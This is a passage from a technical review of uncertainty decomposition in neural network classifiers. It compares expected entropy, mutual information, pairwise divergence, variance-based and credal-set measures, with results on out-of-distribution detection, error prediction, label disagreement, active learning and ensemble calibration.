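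Other researchers doubt the demand itself. Sale and colleagues adopt the list but acknowledge that statisticians and decision theorists dispute the idea that a uniform distribution represents maximal ignorance. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated predictor may have a flat second-order distribution.

Aldomà and colleagues stress that neither definition accounts for hypotheses outside the sample. When all the networks in an ensemble agree on a wrong label, both definitions give zero.

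### A shared ceiling

Expected entropy and mutual information add up to predictive entropy, and their sum cannot exceed $\ln C$. Wimmer and colleagues argue that no ideal pair of measures could satisfy both conditions.

1. Before any data arrive, total uncertainty should be at its maximum.
2. Epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum too, since the learner knows nothing.
3. On a common scale, the two maxima are the same number.
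4. If the parts add up to the total, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the coin is fair.

The proposed fix is to drop the requirement that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to total uncertainty. Total minus epistemic uncertainty would then be at best a lower bound on the noise, and it would rise towards the true value as the learner's ignorance shrinks. Entropy and mutual information avoid the contradiction only because mutual information violates the second premise.

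The ceiling also affects ordinary inputs. If the expected entropy of a two-class input is 0.6 nats, its mutual information cannot exceed 0.093. Suppose the samples for a medical scan give probabilities of disease spread evenly between 30% and 70%. Many doctors would call that a serious lack of knowledge, yet the mutual information is 0.027 nats, about 4% of the predictive entropy. Ranking scans by mutual information would place this one well below a scan with two samples, at 0% and 20%, whose mutual information is 0.075 nats.

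Sale and colleagues offer a justification for adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They define total uncertainty as the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve with the current belief, aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss if the forecaster first learned the true class probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty as the difference. The two parts sum to the total by definition, and with log loss they are the terms of the entropy identity. Under these definitions, the scan's low epistemic score is correct. Learning the exact risk would reduce the expected log loss by only 0.027 nats, because an outcome with a probability between 30% and 70% is hard to predict even when the probability is known.

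### Replacing the averaged prediction

Mutual information is the average divergence of the sampled predictions from their mean. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute its faults to the use of that mean. They define epistemic uncertainty as the mismatch between the predicting model and the true model. Because the true model is unknown, mutual information uses the averaged prediction instead. But the average need not resemble any plausible model. For the coin with two heads or two tails, it gives heads a probability of one half, which both hypotheses rule out.

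They propose to let every sample take a turn as the truth, weighted by its posterior probability. With $S$ equally weighted samples, the epistemic term becomes the expected pairwise divergence,

$$\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\sum_c p_c^{(s)}\ln\frac{p_c^{(s)}}{p_c^{(t)}},$$

and the aleatoric term stays the expected entropy. The new term equals the mutual information plus the mean divergence of the averaged prediction from the samples, so it is never smaller. For the three samples with logits (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2), it is 1.561 nats, compared with a mutual information of 0.428.

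The double sum has 10,000 pairs for 100 samples, but nobody has to compute them one by one. The sum of the two terms equals

$$-\sum_c \bar p_c\,\frac1S\sum_t \ln p_c^{(t)},$$

and subtracting the expected entropy gives the pairwise divergence. This takes about as much work as the predictive entropy.

The greater drawback of the pairwise divergence is instability. Its formula averages logarithms of probabilities, as logit averaging does, so a single sample that gives a class almost no probability can dominate the result. If the first sample's logits were (60, 0) instead of (6, 0), the mutual information would rise from 0.428 to 0.434, while the pairwise divergence would rise from 1.6 to 12.1. The divergence is infinite if one sample gives a class zero probability and another does not. Schweighofer and colleagues note in their 2024 comparison that, of the stand-ins they considered for the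 true model, only the averaged prediction guarantees finite values.

For the uniform belief about a coin, the pairwise divergence is 0.5 nats, equal to the expected entropy. Ignorance now accounts for half of the uncertainty instead of 28%, and the total of 1 nat exceeds ln 2, the maximum predictive entropy for a coin. Conflict still scores higher than ignorance, and its score is infinite for the coin with two heads or two tails, which Schweighofer and colleagues regard as right.

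They tested how well the measure separates ordinary ImageNet photographs from two other sets. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the training classes, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Each cell gives the AUROC for mutual information first, then for pairwise divergence.

| Source of samples | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.682 / 0.720 | 0.829 / 0.860 |
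| Sampling the posterior with a Markov chain | 0.675 / 0.689 | 0.785 / 0.792 |
| Ensemble of last layers | 0.561 / 0.605 | 0.694 / 0.813 |
| Ensemble of different pretrained models | 0.717 / 0.718 | 0.890 / 0.880 |

Pairwise divergence did better in seven of eight comparisons. The biggest gains came with the ensemble of last layers, but expected entropy alone scored 0.600 and 0.818 there, so the new measure only matched the term it was meant to complement. With different pretrained models, which gave the best scores on ImageNet-A, there was no gain.

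The 2024 comparison also shows how much the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" depend on the model that a user deploys. If the user uses the averaged prediction both to classify and as the best available guess at the truth, the mismatch between the two is zero, and the whole predictive entropy counts as aleatoric. If the user instead draws one network at random for each prediction, the total is the same, but the mutual information counts as epistemic.

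### Noise relative to features and models

Suppose an input has two yes-or-no features, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is A when the features agree and B when they differ. Three users collect unlimited data. The first records only the first feature. The second records both but fits a logistic regression, in which each feature shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. The third records both and trains a small neural network.

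| Features | Model | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both | Logistic regression | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both | Neural network | 0 | 0 |

The first two users would conclude that the labels are pure noise, although a simple rule determines every one of them.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the second row. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that counts as aleatoric any uncertainty the best model in the chosen class still has, and another that counts only uncertainty no model could remove. Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the remainder, so the choice changes both quantities. A user who follows the first convention treats the second row as noise and has no reason to try a richer model.

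*Subjective Risk Decomposition* reports an experiment on a two-class problem with known probabilities and a curved boundary between the classes. Logistic regression and neural networks with one or two hidden units stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data they received. This excess uncertainty vanished as the networks became wider. The paper concludes that asking whether uncertainty is reducible is incomplete unless one specifies the resource that would reduce it, which could be data, a larger model or more computation.

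The dependence is harmless for anyone who treats the two terms as a convention, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) recommends. A user with fixed features and a fixed model, who can only collect more labeled examples, needs exactly the relative distinction. The distinction becomes misleading when someone reports the expected entropy as a fact about the data, for instance to argue that a diagnosis cannot be made more accurate.

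### Uncertainty as expected loss

None of these objections is to the mathematics. Mutual information is exactly the expected gain in information that Houlsby and colleagues wanted. Wimmer and colleagues call the numbers "clearly correct and meaningful" but reject the name "epistemic uncertainty" for mutual information.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two names cannot cover everything researchers want them to mean. They start from a decision instead. Someone must choose an action $a$ without knowing the outcome $z$, and a loss function $\ell(a,z)$ gives the cost. Uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action under the current belief:

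$$h[p] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

If the action is a probability forecast scored by log loss, $h$ is Shannon entropy. If the action is a single number scored by squared error, $h$ is variance. If the action is to name a class and every mistake has a loss of 1, $h$ is one minus the highest probability.

For the medical scan with a risk between 30% and 70%, a doctor who has to say "disease" or "no disease" is wrong half of the time. Knowing the exact risk would cut the error rate to 40%. For the scan with two samples at 0% and 20%, knowing the risk would change nothing, because the right answer is "no disease" either way. Mutual information ranks the second scan higher, even though the doctor would gain only from learning more about the first.

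Reducible uncertainty, in this account, is the expected fall in $h$ when new data arrive, and irreducible uncertainty is what remains after unlimited data. Both depend on the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected, but neither requires random weights. The fall can be negative, meaning that $h$ rises. Suppose a fair coin lands heads three times in a row, which happens one time in eight. Starting from the uniform belief, the forecast for heads is then 0.8, and the predictive entropy is 0.500 nats. The mutual information is 0.084, which would suggest that more tosses will lower the entropy, but they will raise it to 0.693. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* also argues that mutual information does not match the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part, and it describes observations whose net value is negative.

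Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, expected entropy is the model's best estimate of the predictive entropy that will remain after unlimited data, and mutual information is its best estimate of how much predictive entropy will eventually fall. For the coin with a uniform belief over its bias, the eventual fall is 0.693 if the coin has two heads and 0 if it is fair. The average over all biases is 0.193, which is the mutual information. This estimate is right on average if the belief is right, but it can be far off for a particular coin.

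In the settings that Bickford Smith and colleagues studied, plain predictive entropy tended to estimate the long-run fall in predictive entropy better than mutual information did, yet choosing data by mutual information gave better models in active learning. They suggest that this is because active learning depends on what the model will learn from the next label. In simulations with between 1 and 1,000 observations, mutual information was closer to the true one-step information gain about the parameters than to the long-run fall in predictive entropy. They don't claim that this holds everywhere.

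Their framework does not give an easily computed answer. The true reduction in uncertainty depends on future real-world data, so a user has to simulate that data with the same model whose knowledge is in doubt, and the simulation gets less reliable the further ahead it runs. The user must also know the loss, which is hard for a general-purpose classifier whose predictions serve many decisions. In practice, they recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount of new data rather than relying on the split into reducible and irreducible parts.

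### Variances and sets of distributions

Sale and colleagues keep the second-order distribution and replace log loss with squared error, one class at a time. With $v_c$ for the variance of class $c$'s probability across samples, the law of total variance gives

$$\underbrace{\sum_c \bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_c \frac1S\sum_s p_c^{(s)}\big(1-p_c^{(s)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_c v_c}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

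The epistemic part now has the last property on Wimmer and colleagues' list, since shifting all the samples by the same amount doesn't change their variance. Each class also has its own three uncertainty values. In the researchers' example of a tumour scan, most of the uncertainty is about lung cancer and lymphoma, and little is about melanoma, so a hospital could ask experts to label more examples of the first two.

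Replacing entropy with variance does not resolve the objection about ignorance, because the epistemic part is still largest when the samples are certain of different classes. Under the uniform belief, the epistemic part is $1/(C+1)$ of the total. This is 33% for two classes, slightly more than with entropy, but only 9% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand, where mutual information's share is 16% and 6%. Variance also lacks mutual information's extra sensitivity to disagreement about rare classes.

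In practice, variance-based and entropy-based measures perform similarly. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and used the epistemic scores to distinguish handwritten digits from clothing. The AUROC was 0.882 for variance and 0.895 for mutual information. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it was 0.761 for variance and 0.760 for mutual information. Rejecting the most uncertain CIFAR-10 images improved accuracy about equally with either measure of total uncertainty.

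A more radical approach replaces the second-order distribution with a credal set, which is a set of class-probability vectors that are all plausible, with none weighted above another. Complete ignorance about a coin is represented by the set of all biases from 0 to 1, which avoids the definite opinion implied by a uniform distribution over them. A common way to score a credal set takes its highest entropy as total uncertainty, its lowest as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. For complete ignorance about the coin, these are 0.693, 0 and 0.693, the result that Wimmer and colleagues wanted. The aleatoric score is a lower bound on the noise if the set contains the true class probabilities.

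*probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty, lists other scores such as the generalised Hartley measure, which reflects how unspecific a set is, and the upper entropy, which reflects conflict. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) adds a recent score that uses the total variation distance.

Because the set has no weights, one odd sample can determine its score. Suppose nine networks give class A a probability of 0.5 and a tenth gives it 0.99. The mutual information is 0.059 nats, but the set spanning their forecasts runs from 0.5 to 0.99 and has an epistemic score of 0.637. The score also doesn't distinguish conflict from ignorance. If half the samples are at 0 and half at 1, the set includes every probability between them, so its score is the same as under complete ignorance. A set gives no single forecast, so a user who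 has to act needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case in the set.

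## What experiments show

Expected entropy and mutual information can be useful even if the objections to their interpretation are right, as long as they rank inputs well for a particular task, such as detecting errors or unfamiliar images. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, and the results vary with the task, the data set and the size of the network.

### Two parts that rise together

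If expected entropy captured only noise and mutual information only ignorance, the inputs that score highest on one would often differ from those that score highest on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on a large scale in a 2024 benchmark. They started from ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs and trained each uncertainty method for 50 epochs, with five random seeds. For each of the twelve methods that supply a second-order distribution, they ranked the test photographs by expected entropy and by mutual information, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

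On ImageNet the correlation between mutual information and expected entropy was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Adding corrupted photographs, which should raise epistemic uncertainty, hardly lowered the correlations on ImageNet. Sorting photographs by mutual information therefore gives much the same order as sorting them by expected entropy.

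Some correlation between expected entropy and epistemic uncertainty is legitimate. ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs, so a network has less training data for them and should have higher epistemic uncertainty there. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced expected entropy with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same photographs. This disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.45 with the models' epistemic uncertainty, and they attribute the rest of the correlation with expected entropy to the formulas. The gap is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because a few people's votes are a noisy measure of ambiguity, and noise lowers correlation.

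The softmax alone produces much of the coupling. Suppose two networks' logit margins for class A over class B always differ by 2, and only the average of the two margins changes from photograph to photograph.

| Leads of A in the two networks | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.582 | 0.111 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.387 | 0.050 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.116 | 0.009 |

The networks' logits differ by the same amount in every row, but the softmax flattens out as the top class's lead grows, so both parts of the entropy shrink together. Both numbers are calculated correctly, since a label gives little information about which network is right when both are already confident of the same class. But most ordinary test photographs differ mainly in how clear-cut they are, which affects both parts.

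In a 2026 experiment, Aldomà and colleagues found the same coupling in ensembles of five small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Average mutual information rose roughly as the logarithm of expected entropy. When they swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set, accuracy fell and mean expected entropy rose, while mean mutual information stayed about constant, which is how the two parts are supposed to behave. Across individual images, however, the two still rose together as closely as before.

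This helps explain why de Jong and colleagues, who changed the training data, got more favourable results for the entropy identity than the benchmark did. They averaged each score over a whole test set, and those averages can respond correctly to label noise even if the two scores rank individual photographs in nearly the same order.

Uncertainty scores are less correlated when they come from different parts of a network. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a network's internal features for an image lie from the typical features of the nearest class. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the uncertainty of an ordinary single network, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.15. They suspect that expected entropy and mutual information are so similar partly because both are computed from the same logits.

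### Unfamiliar inputs

*Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) makes an influential case against using a single network's entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and artificial ones that could plausibly be read as two or more numbers, then computed the entropy of its softmax output. The entropy separated ambiguous digits from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC for separating all the digits from pictures of clothing was lower, at 0.84, because some clothing got low entropy and the rest got high values that overlapped with those of the ambiguous digits.

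They also proved that this failure follows from the success of ensembles. Suppose an ensemble gives two inputs the same predictive entropy but gives the first higher mutual information. The first must then have lower expected entropy, so some members must give it a lower softmax entropy than some members give the second. In the extreme case of the blurred photograph and the unusual animal, each network gives an uncertain prediction for the photograph and a confident one for the animal, so someone using only one network would take the animal for the easier picture.

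Mukhoti and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs only one network, which they call Deep Deterministic Uncertainty.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with constraints that keep it from mapping very different images to the same internal features.
2. Fit one Gaussian distribution per class to the features of the training images.
3. For a new image, compute the density of the fitted Gaussians at its features. A low density marks the image as unfamiliar.
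4. If the density is high, use the softmax entropy as a measure of ambiguity. If it is low, ignore the entropy, which could take any value.

On the digits and clothing, the feature density had an AUROC of 0.998. It reached only 0.81 in the older LeNet network, which lacked the constraints. Further tests used larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar but show other classes.

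| Score | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of one network | 0.930 | 0.881 |
| Predictive entropy of five networks | 0.977 | 0.914 |
| Mutual information of five networks | 0.976 | 0.914 |
| Feature density of one network | 0.979 | 0.918 |

Averaging over five networks removed much of the weakness of a single network's entropy. Splitting the entropy to subtract the part due to ambiguous images gave no further improvement. This is unsurprising for CIFAR-10, whose creators chose clear pictures with little ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that predictive entropy works as a detector only on such curated data.

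The advantage of feature density did not carry over to ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary and mildly corrupted photographs and tested how well each method could tell them apart. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis method came first, but it had been trained on exactly this kind and strength of corruption, and it lost its lead at the next strength up. Detecting a slightly degraded photograph is a different problem from detecting a shirt among digits, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

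In a 2026 experiment, Aldomà and colleagues found many ordinary images, as well as house numbers, among the images with the highest predictive entropy. Most of the difference from the table above comes from the networks. The ensemble in the table classified 96.75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the small networks in the 2026 experiment, trained without image distortions, classified about 68% correctly. A network that misclassifies a third of the ordinary images should be uncertain about many of them, so their entropies overlap with those of the house numbers. The mixture also contained four CIFAR-10 images for every house number, so even a fairly good detector would flag many ordinary images.

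Mutual information still rose with expected entropy when the mixture contained a larger share of house numbers. But at any given expected entropy, mutual information fell as that share grew, whereas a measure of unfamiliarity should have risen. Detection was even worse when noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images replaced the house numbers.

### Why expected entropy can be the better detector

On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that expected entropy almost always beat mutual information at telling corrupted photographs from ordinary ones. Schweighofer and colleagues found the same pattern with an ensemble of last layers on two other sets of unusual photographs. These results conflict with the theory, in which expected entropy is supposed to measure noise and so should be useless for finding unfamiliar inputs.

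Several explanations have been proposed, and all of them could be partly true. One is that mutual information is at most $\ln S$, but this cannot be the main cause for mildly corrupted photographs, because five networks rarely each predict a different class with certainty on such images. Mucsányi and colleagues see the result as another consequence of entanglement. If both parts of the entropy mostly measure how clear-cut an image is, the larger and steadier part will be the better detector, regardless of which kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

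The test may also favour expected entropy. Blur and noise destroy information, so a corrupted photograph is more ambiguous than the original as well as less familiar. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when they compare their scores with human labels only for mild corruption, because people might label heavily corrupted photographs differently. This explanation doesn't apply to a sharp photograph of a house number, which a person can read easily. For such images, the networks' disagreement may instead be counted in their expected entropy.

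### Larger networks, less disagreement

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows how averaging can hide disagreement between networks. A large collection of networks is divided into groups, and each group's averaged prediction is treated as one sample. If half of all the networks are certain that an unusual animal is a cat and half are certain it is a dog, the predictive entropy is 0.693 nats whatever the group size, but the share attributed to disagreement between samples depends on how large the groups are.

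| Networks per group | Expected entropy | Mutual information between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

The individual networks disagree as much in the last row as in the first. Large groups resemble each other, so nearly all of the disagreement falls within them, where the formula counts it as noise. Kirsch confirmed the effect by regrouping 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With larger groups, the mutual information on images of house numbers collapsed, and the AUROC for detecting them slowly declined.

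Kirsch suggests that a single wide network behaves like an ensemble of ensembles, because its layers average over many units. Consistent with this, mutual information fell as simple networks trained on MNIST grew wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, also found that epistemic uncertainty collapses in large models. It sometimes collapsed when training data were scarce too, which is when it should be highest.

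The evidence that larger networks disagree less is stronger than the evidence for the proposed reason, hidden averaging within each network. Kirsch concedes that other explanations could fit the same results. One is that larger networks depend less on their random starting weights. Deep ensembles vary only the randomness of training, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* reports that this randomness matters more than which training examples the networks see. If wide networks learn similar functions whatever their starting weights, an ensemble's mutual information will fall even if the amount of data stays the same. One result supports hidden averaging. Kirsch could split large vision models into sub-models whose predictions differed, and so recover some of the lost disagreement.

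If hidden averaging is the right account, it also explains why expected entropy detects unfamiliar inputs. In the table, groups of ten networks have an expected entropy of 0.640 for the unusual animal, although each individual network makes a fully confident prediction. In a wide network that averages internally, uncertainty from lack of knowledge would likewise appear as noise. Nobody has yet tested this link directly.

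Detection can improve even when disagreement shrinks. In the MNIST experiment, the AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly as the networks grew wider, although the gap between the average scores of digits and clothing narrowed. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. However, a user who kept the same mutual information threshold when moving from a small network to a larger one would flag far fewer inputs.

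### Predicting errors

The highest softmax probability of a single network is the obvious alternative to predictive entropy for deciding when a classifier should abstain, and it requires no sampling. In the ImageNet benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones. They used whichever of up to 14 summary scores worked best for each method, so a poor choice of score would not hold back the sampling methods. Most methods' AUROC was within 0.014 of an ordinary network's.

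The exceptions were two evidential methods, which train a network to output a second-order distribution directly. Their uncertainty estimates were considerably better at identifying misclassified inputs, but the methods also misclassified more inputs, and the advantage disappeared among models of similar accuracy. When the researchers measured average accuracy after abstaining on the most uncertain inputs, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, and only a few beat the ordinary network.

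Two further results limit how far findings on small images generalise. As Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs more heavily, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed nearly constant. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. The ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 also differed substantially from the ranking on ImageNet for nine of their thirteen tasks.

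More recent work has not changed this conclusion. Aldomà and colleagues removed the most uncertain images step by step from a mixture of CIFAR-10 and house-number images and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information gave the worst results, while expected entropy and the highest softmax probability both did better. The design partly explains this order. With 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and every house number counted as an error, about 46% of all predictions are wrong, and more than half of those are ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10 images. A score that detects ordinary mistakes therefore does well even if it can't detect house numbers. They also tested an ideal score based on each image's actual probability under the training distribution. It did much better than all the others, but nobody knows that probability in practice.

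Results on text are similar. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 28 emotions (counting "neutral"). They kept a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, fixed and trained only a final linear layer, or head. They drew samples using dropout (20 runs), an ensemble of five heads, or a Markov chain that yields 30 settings of the head's weights. The chain alternates between large steps, which move it to new regions of the posterior, and small noisy steps, during which it collects samples. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones on the test set.

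| Source of samples | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Single head, no sampling | 0.683 | none |
| Dropout | 0.679 | 0.537 |
| Ensemble | 0.679 | 0.526 |
| Markov chain | 0.698 | 0.639 |

Neither dropout nor the ensemble did better than the entropy of a single head, and the Markov chain did better by 0.015. Mutual information was close to chance for dropout and the ensemble. This is probably due to the study's design, since a linear layer on fixed features has essentially one best setting, and heads that start from different weights end up near it. The main comparison leaves out the highest class probability, so the study can't show whether entropy beats it on text.

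Theory gives little reason to expect entropy to detect errors better than the highest predicted probability, which is a more direct score for them. Sampling can improve the predicted probabilities, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to two networks that classify pictures of clothing, and the more accurate network was markedly overconfident.

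### Ambiguity and human labellers

Expected entropy is meant to measure label noise, so it should be high for photographs that people label differently. Data sets with several labels per input allow a direct test of this. Mucsányi and colleagues computed the entropy of the votes for each ImageNet photograph, then the rank correlation between these entropies and each method's best uncertainty score. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all methods. Even a perfect score could not reach a correlation of 1, because many photographs have tied vote entropies, and the highest achievable correlation is unknown.

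Mutual information also predicted the votes notably well, although in theory it should be unrelated to them. So expected entropy agrees moderately with the voters, but this agreement is not evidence that expected entropy measures something mutual information misses.

Labellers often disagree in language tasks. Three to five people labelled each GoEmotions comment, and one might see annoyance where another saw disappointment. Inoshita and Ueno trained model heads on either the labellers' vote shares or the majority label. For each of 23 emotions, they compared the comments' mean expected entropy with how often the labellers disagreed. The table shows the rank correlations on validation data.

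| Source of samples | Trained on vote shares | Trained on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Markov chain | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The Markov chain did best, but its correlation of 0.49 is based on only 23 emotions and is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.78. On test data, the chain's two correlations dropped to 0.34 and 0.42. Oddly, every method tracked disagreement better after training on majority labels, which hide the disagreement. A correlation across emotions also shows only that some emotions are harder for the model than others, not whether the model can identify the particular comments that people disagree about.

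Inoshita and Ueno measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the averaged prediction and the shares of votes for individual comments. This divergence is 0 if the two match and at most 1 bit. The Markov chain came closest, at 0.490, compared with 0.527 for the ensemble and 0.534 for a single head. The order reversed after they rescaled every method's forecasts with one fitted temperature.

| Source of samples | Divergence from the votes, before / after | Calibration error, before / after |
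|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.534 / 0.482 | 0.085 / 0.095 |
| Dropout | 0.537 / 0.479 | 0.104 / 0.085 |
| Ensemble | 0.527 / 0.470 | 0.107 / 0.078 |
| Markov chain | 0.490 / 0.528 | 0.193 / 0.079 |

Inoshita and Ueno conclude that matching the voters and being calibrated for the majority label are separate goals, and recommend reporting both. In their table, the rescaled plain ensemble matched the votes better than their Markov chain had at any point, and it was as well calibrated. Much of the chain's original advantage seems to have come from how sharp its forecasts were, which one constant can change.

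A few votes also give only a rough measure of how people would label a single comment. If the public would split evenly between two emotions, three labellers will still all agree a quarter of the time, and the data set then records no ambiguity. A model that correctly predicted an even split would count as wrong on those comments.

### Choosing examples to label

Mutual information was designed for active learning, and the evidence there is mixed. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added five at a time. An ensemble of three networks reached 90% accuracy after 195 labels with digits selected by mutual information, and after 210 with digits selected by predictive entropy. Selecting by the softmax entropy of a single network took 270 labels.

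The researchers then filled the pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by predictive entropy used far more of the labeling budget on ambiguous digits than selecting by mutual information did, and the gap widened as the training set grew. A single network trained on digits selected by its own entropy never exceeded 58% accuracy, while one trained on digits selected by feature density reached 85% with 265 labels. This is the clearest practical success of the split, but the researchers built the pool to contain the problem that the split should solve.

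On the GoEmotions comments, the result was the reverse. Inoshita and Ueno added 500 comments in each of 20 rounds, using the Markov chain's samples, and ran every experiment three times. Final accuracy was about 46% with predictive entropy and 45% with random choice. With mutual information, it was 30%, 8% and 20% in the three runs.

Inoshita and Ueno attribute the collapse to an excess of comments with rare emotions. Mutual information gives extra weight to disagreement about improbable classes, and in GoEmotions a few emotions are very common and many are rare. Taking 500 comments at once makes this worse, because the formula scores each comment separately and can select hundreds that are redundant. Variants that score a batch as a whole exist, but the paper leaves testing them to later work. Predictive entropy barely beat random choice, which also suggests that a linear layer on fixed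 features had little to gain from careful selection.

### Calibrating both parts

Networks may also disagree in a useful pattern but by the wrong amount. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, corrects the amount with its two constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Let $f_m$ be the logits of ensemble member $m$ and $\bar f$ their mean over the $M$ members. The adjusted forecast is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}\right).$$

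The shared temperature is $c_1$, and $c_2$ scales the differences between members. With $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 3$, if two networks give class A leads of 3.8 and 4.2 on an ordinary photograph, the adjustment raises the averaged probability of A from 0.982 to 0.991. If their leads on an unusual photograph are 2 and 6, the mean lead is still 4, but the adjustment lowers the probability from 0.939 to 0.538. A single temperature would have moved both probabilities in the same direction.

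Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on predictions from a public collection of language models fine-tuned for six text-classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it, which gave 12 data sets. They formed ensembles of 5 or 50 models by repeatedly adding the model that most reduced the log loss. The 50-model ensembles with JUCAL had a lower log loss than every ensemble without it on all 12 data sets.

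It also improved the ranking of inputs. On most data sets, it raised accuracy on the inputs that remained after the ensemble rejected the most uncertain ones, whereas a single temperature fitted after averaging had practically no effect on this measure. The lists of classes needed to include the right answer with high reliability, usually 99%, were up to 20% shorter. Scaling each member before averaging also shortened these lists and helped the probabilities separate the classes, so part of the gain does not depend on $c_2$.

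The constants also seem to help the epistemic and aleatoric parts respond as expected to the amount of training data. With the full training set rather than a tenth of it, estimated epistemic uncertainty was substantially lower on all six tasks for the ensembles of 50, and lower on five tasks for the ensembles of 5. Aleatoric uncertainty showed no systematic trend. In the image experiments of Wimmer and colleagues and of de Jong and colleagues, by contrast, expected entropy changed with the amount of data.

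This is encouraging but thin evidence that the two parts separate cleanly. It compares only two sizes of training set, and no one added label noise to test whether the epistemic part would stay the same. The constants are also fitted to the log loss of the averaged forecast, which rewards good predictions even if the split is wrong. Heiss and colleagues say that comparing the size of the two parts across data sets and ensembles needs more research.

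Using disagreement to correct the forecast thus helped more than using mutual information to find errors. But the correction can only enlarge existing differences between the networks' logits. If all five networks confidently give a house number the same wrong class with the same logits, $f_m - \bar f$ is zero for each of them, and no value of $c_2$ will make the forecast less certain.
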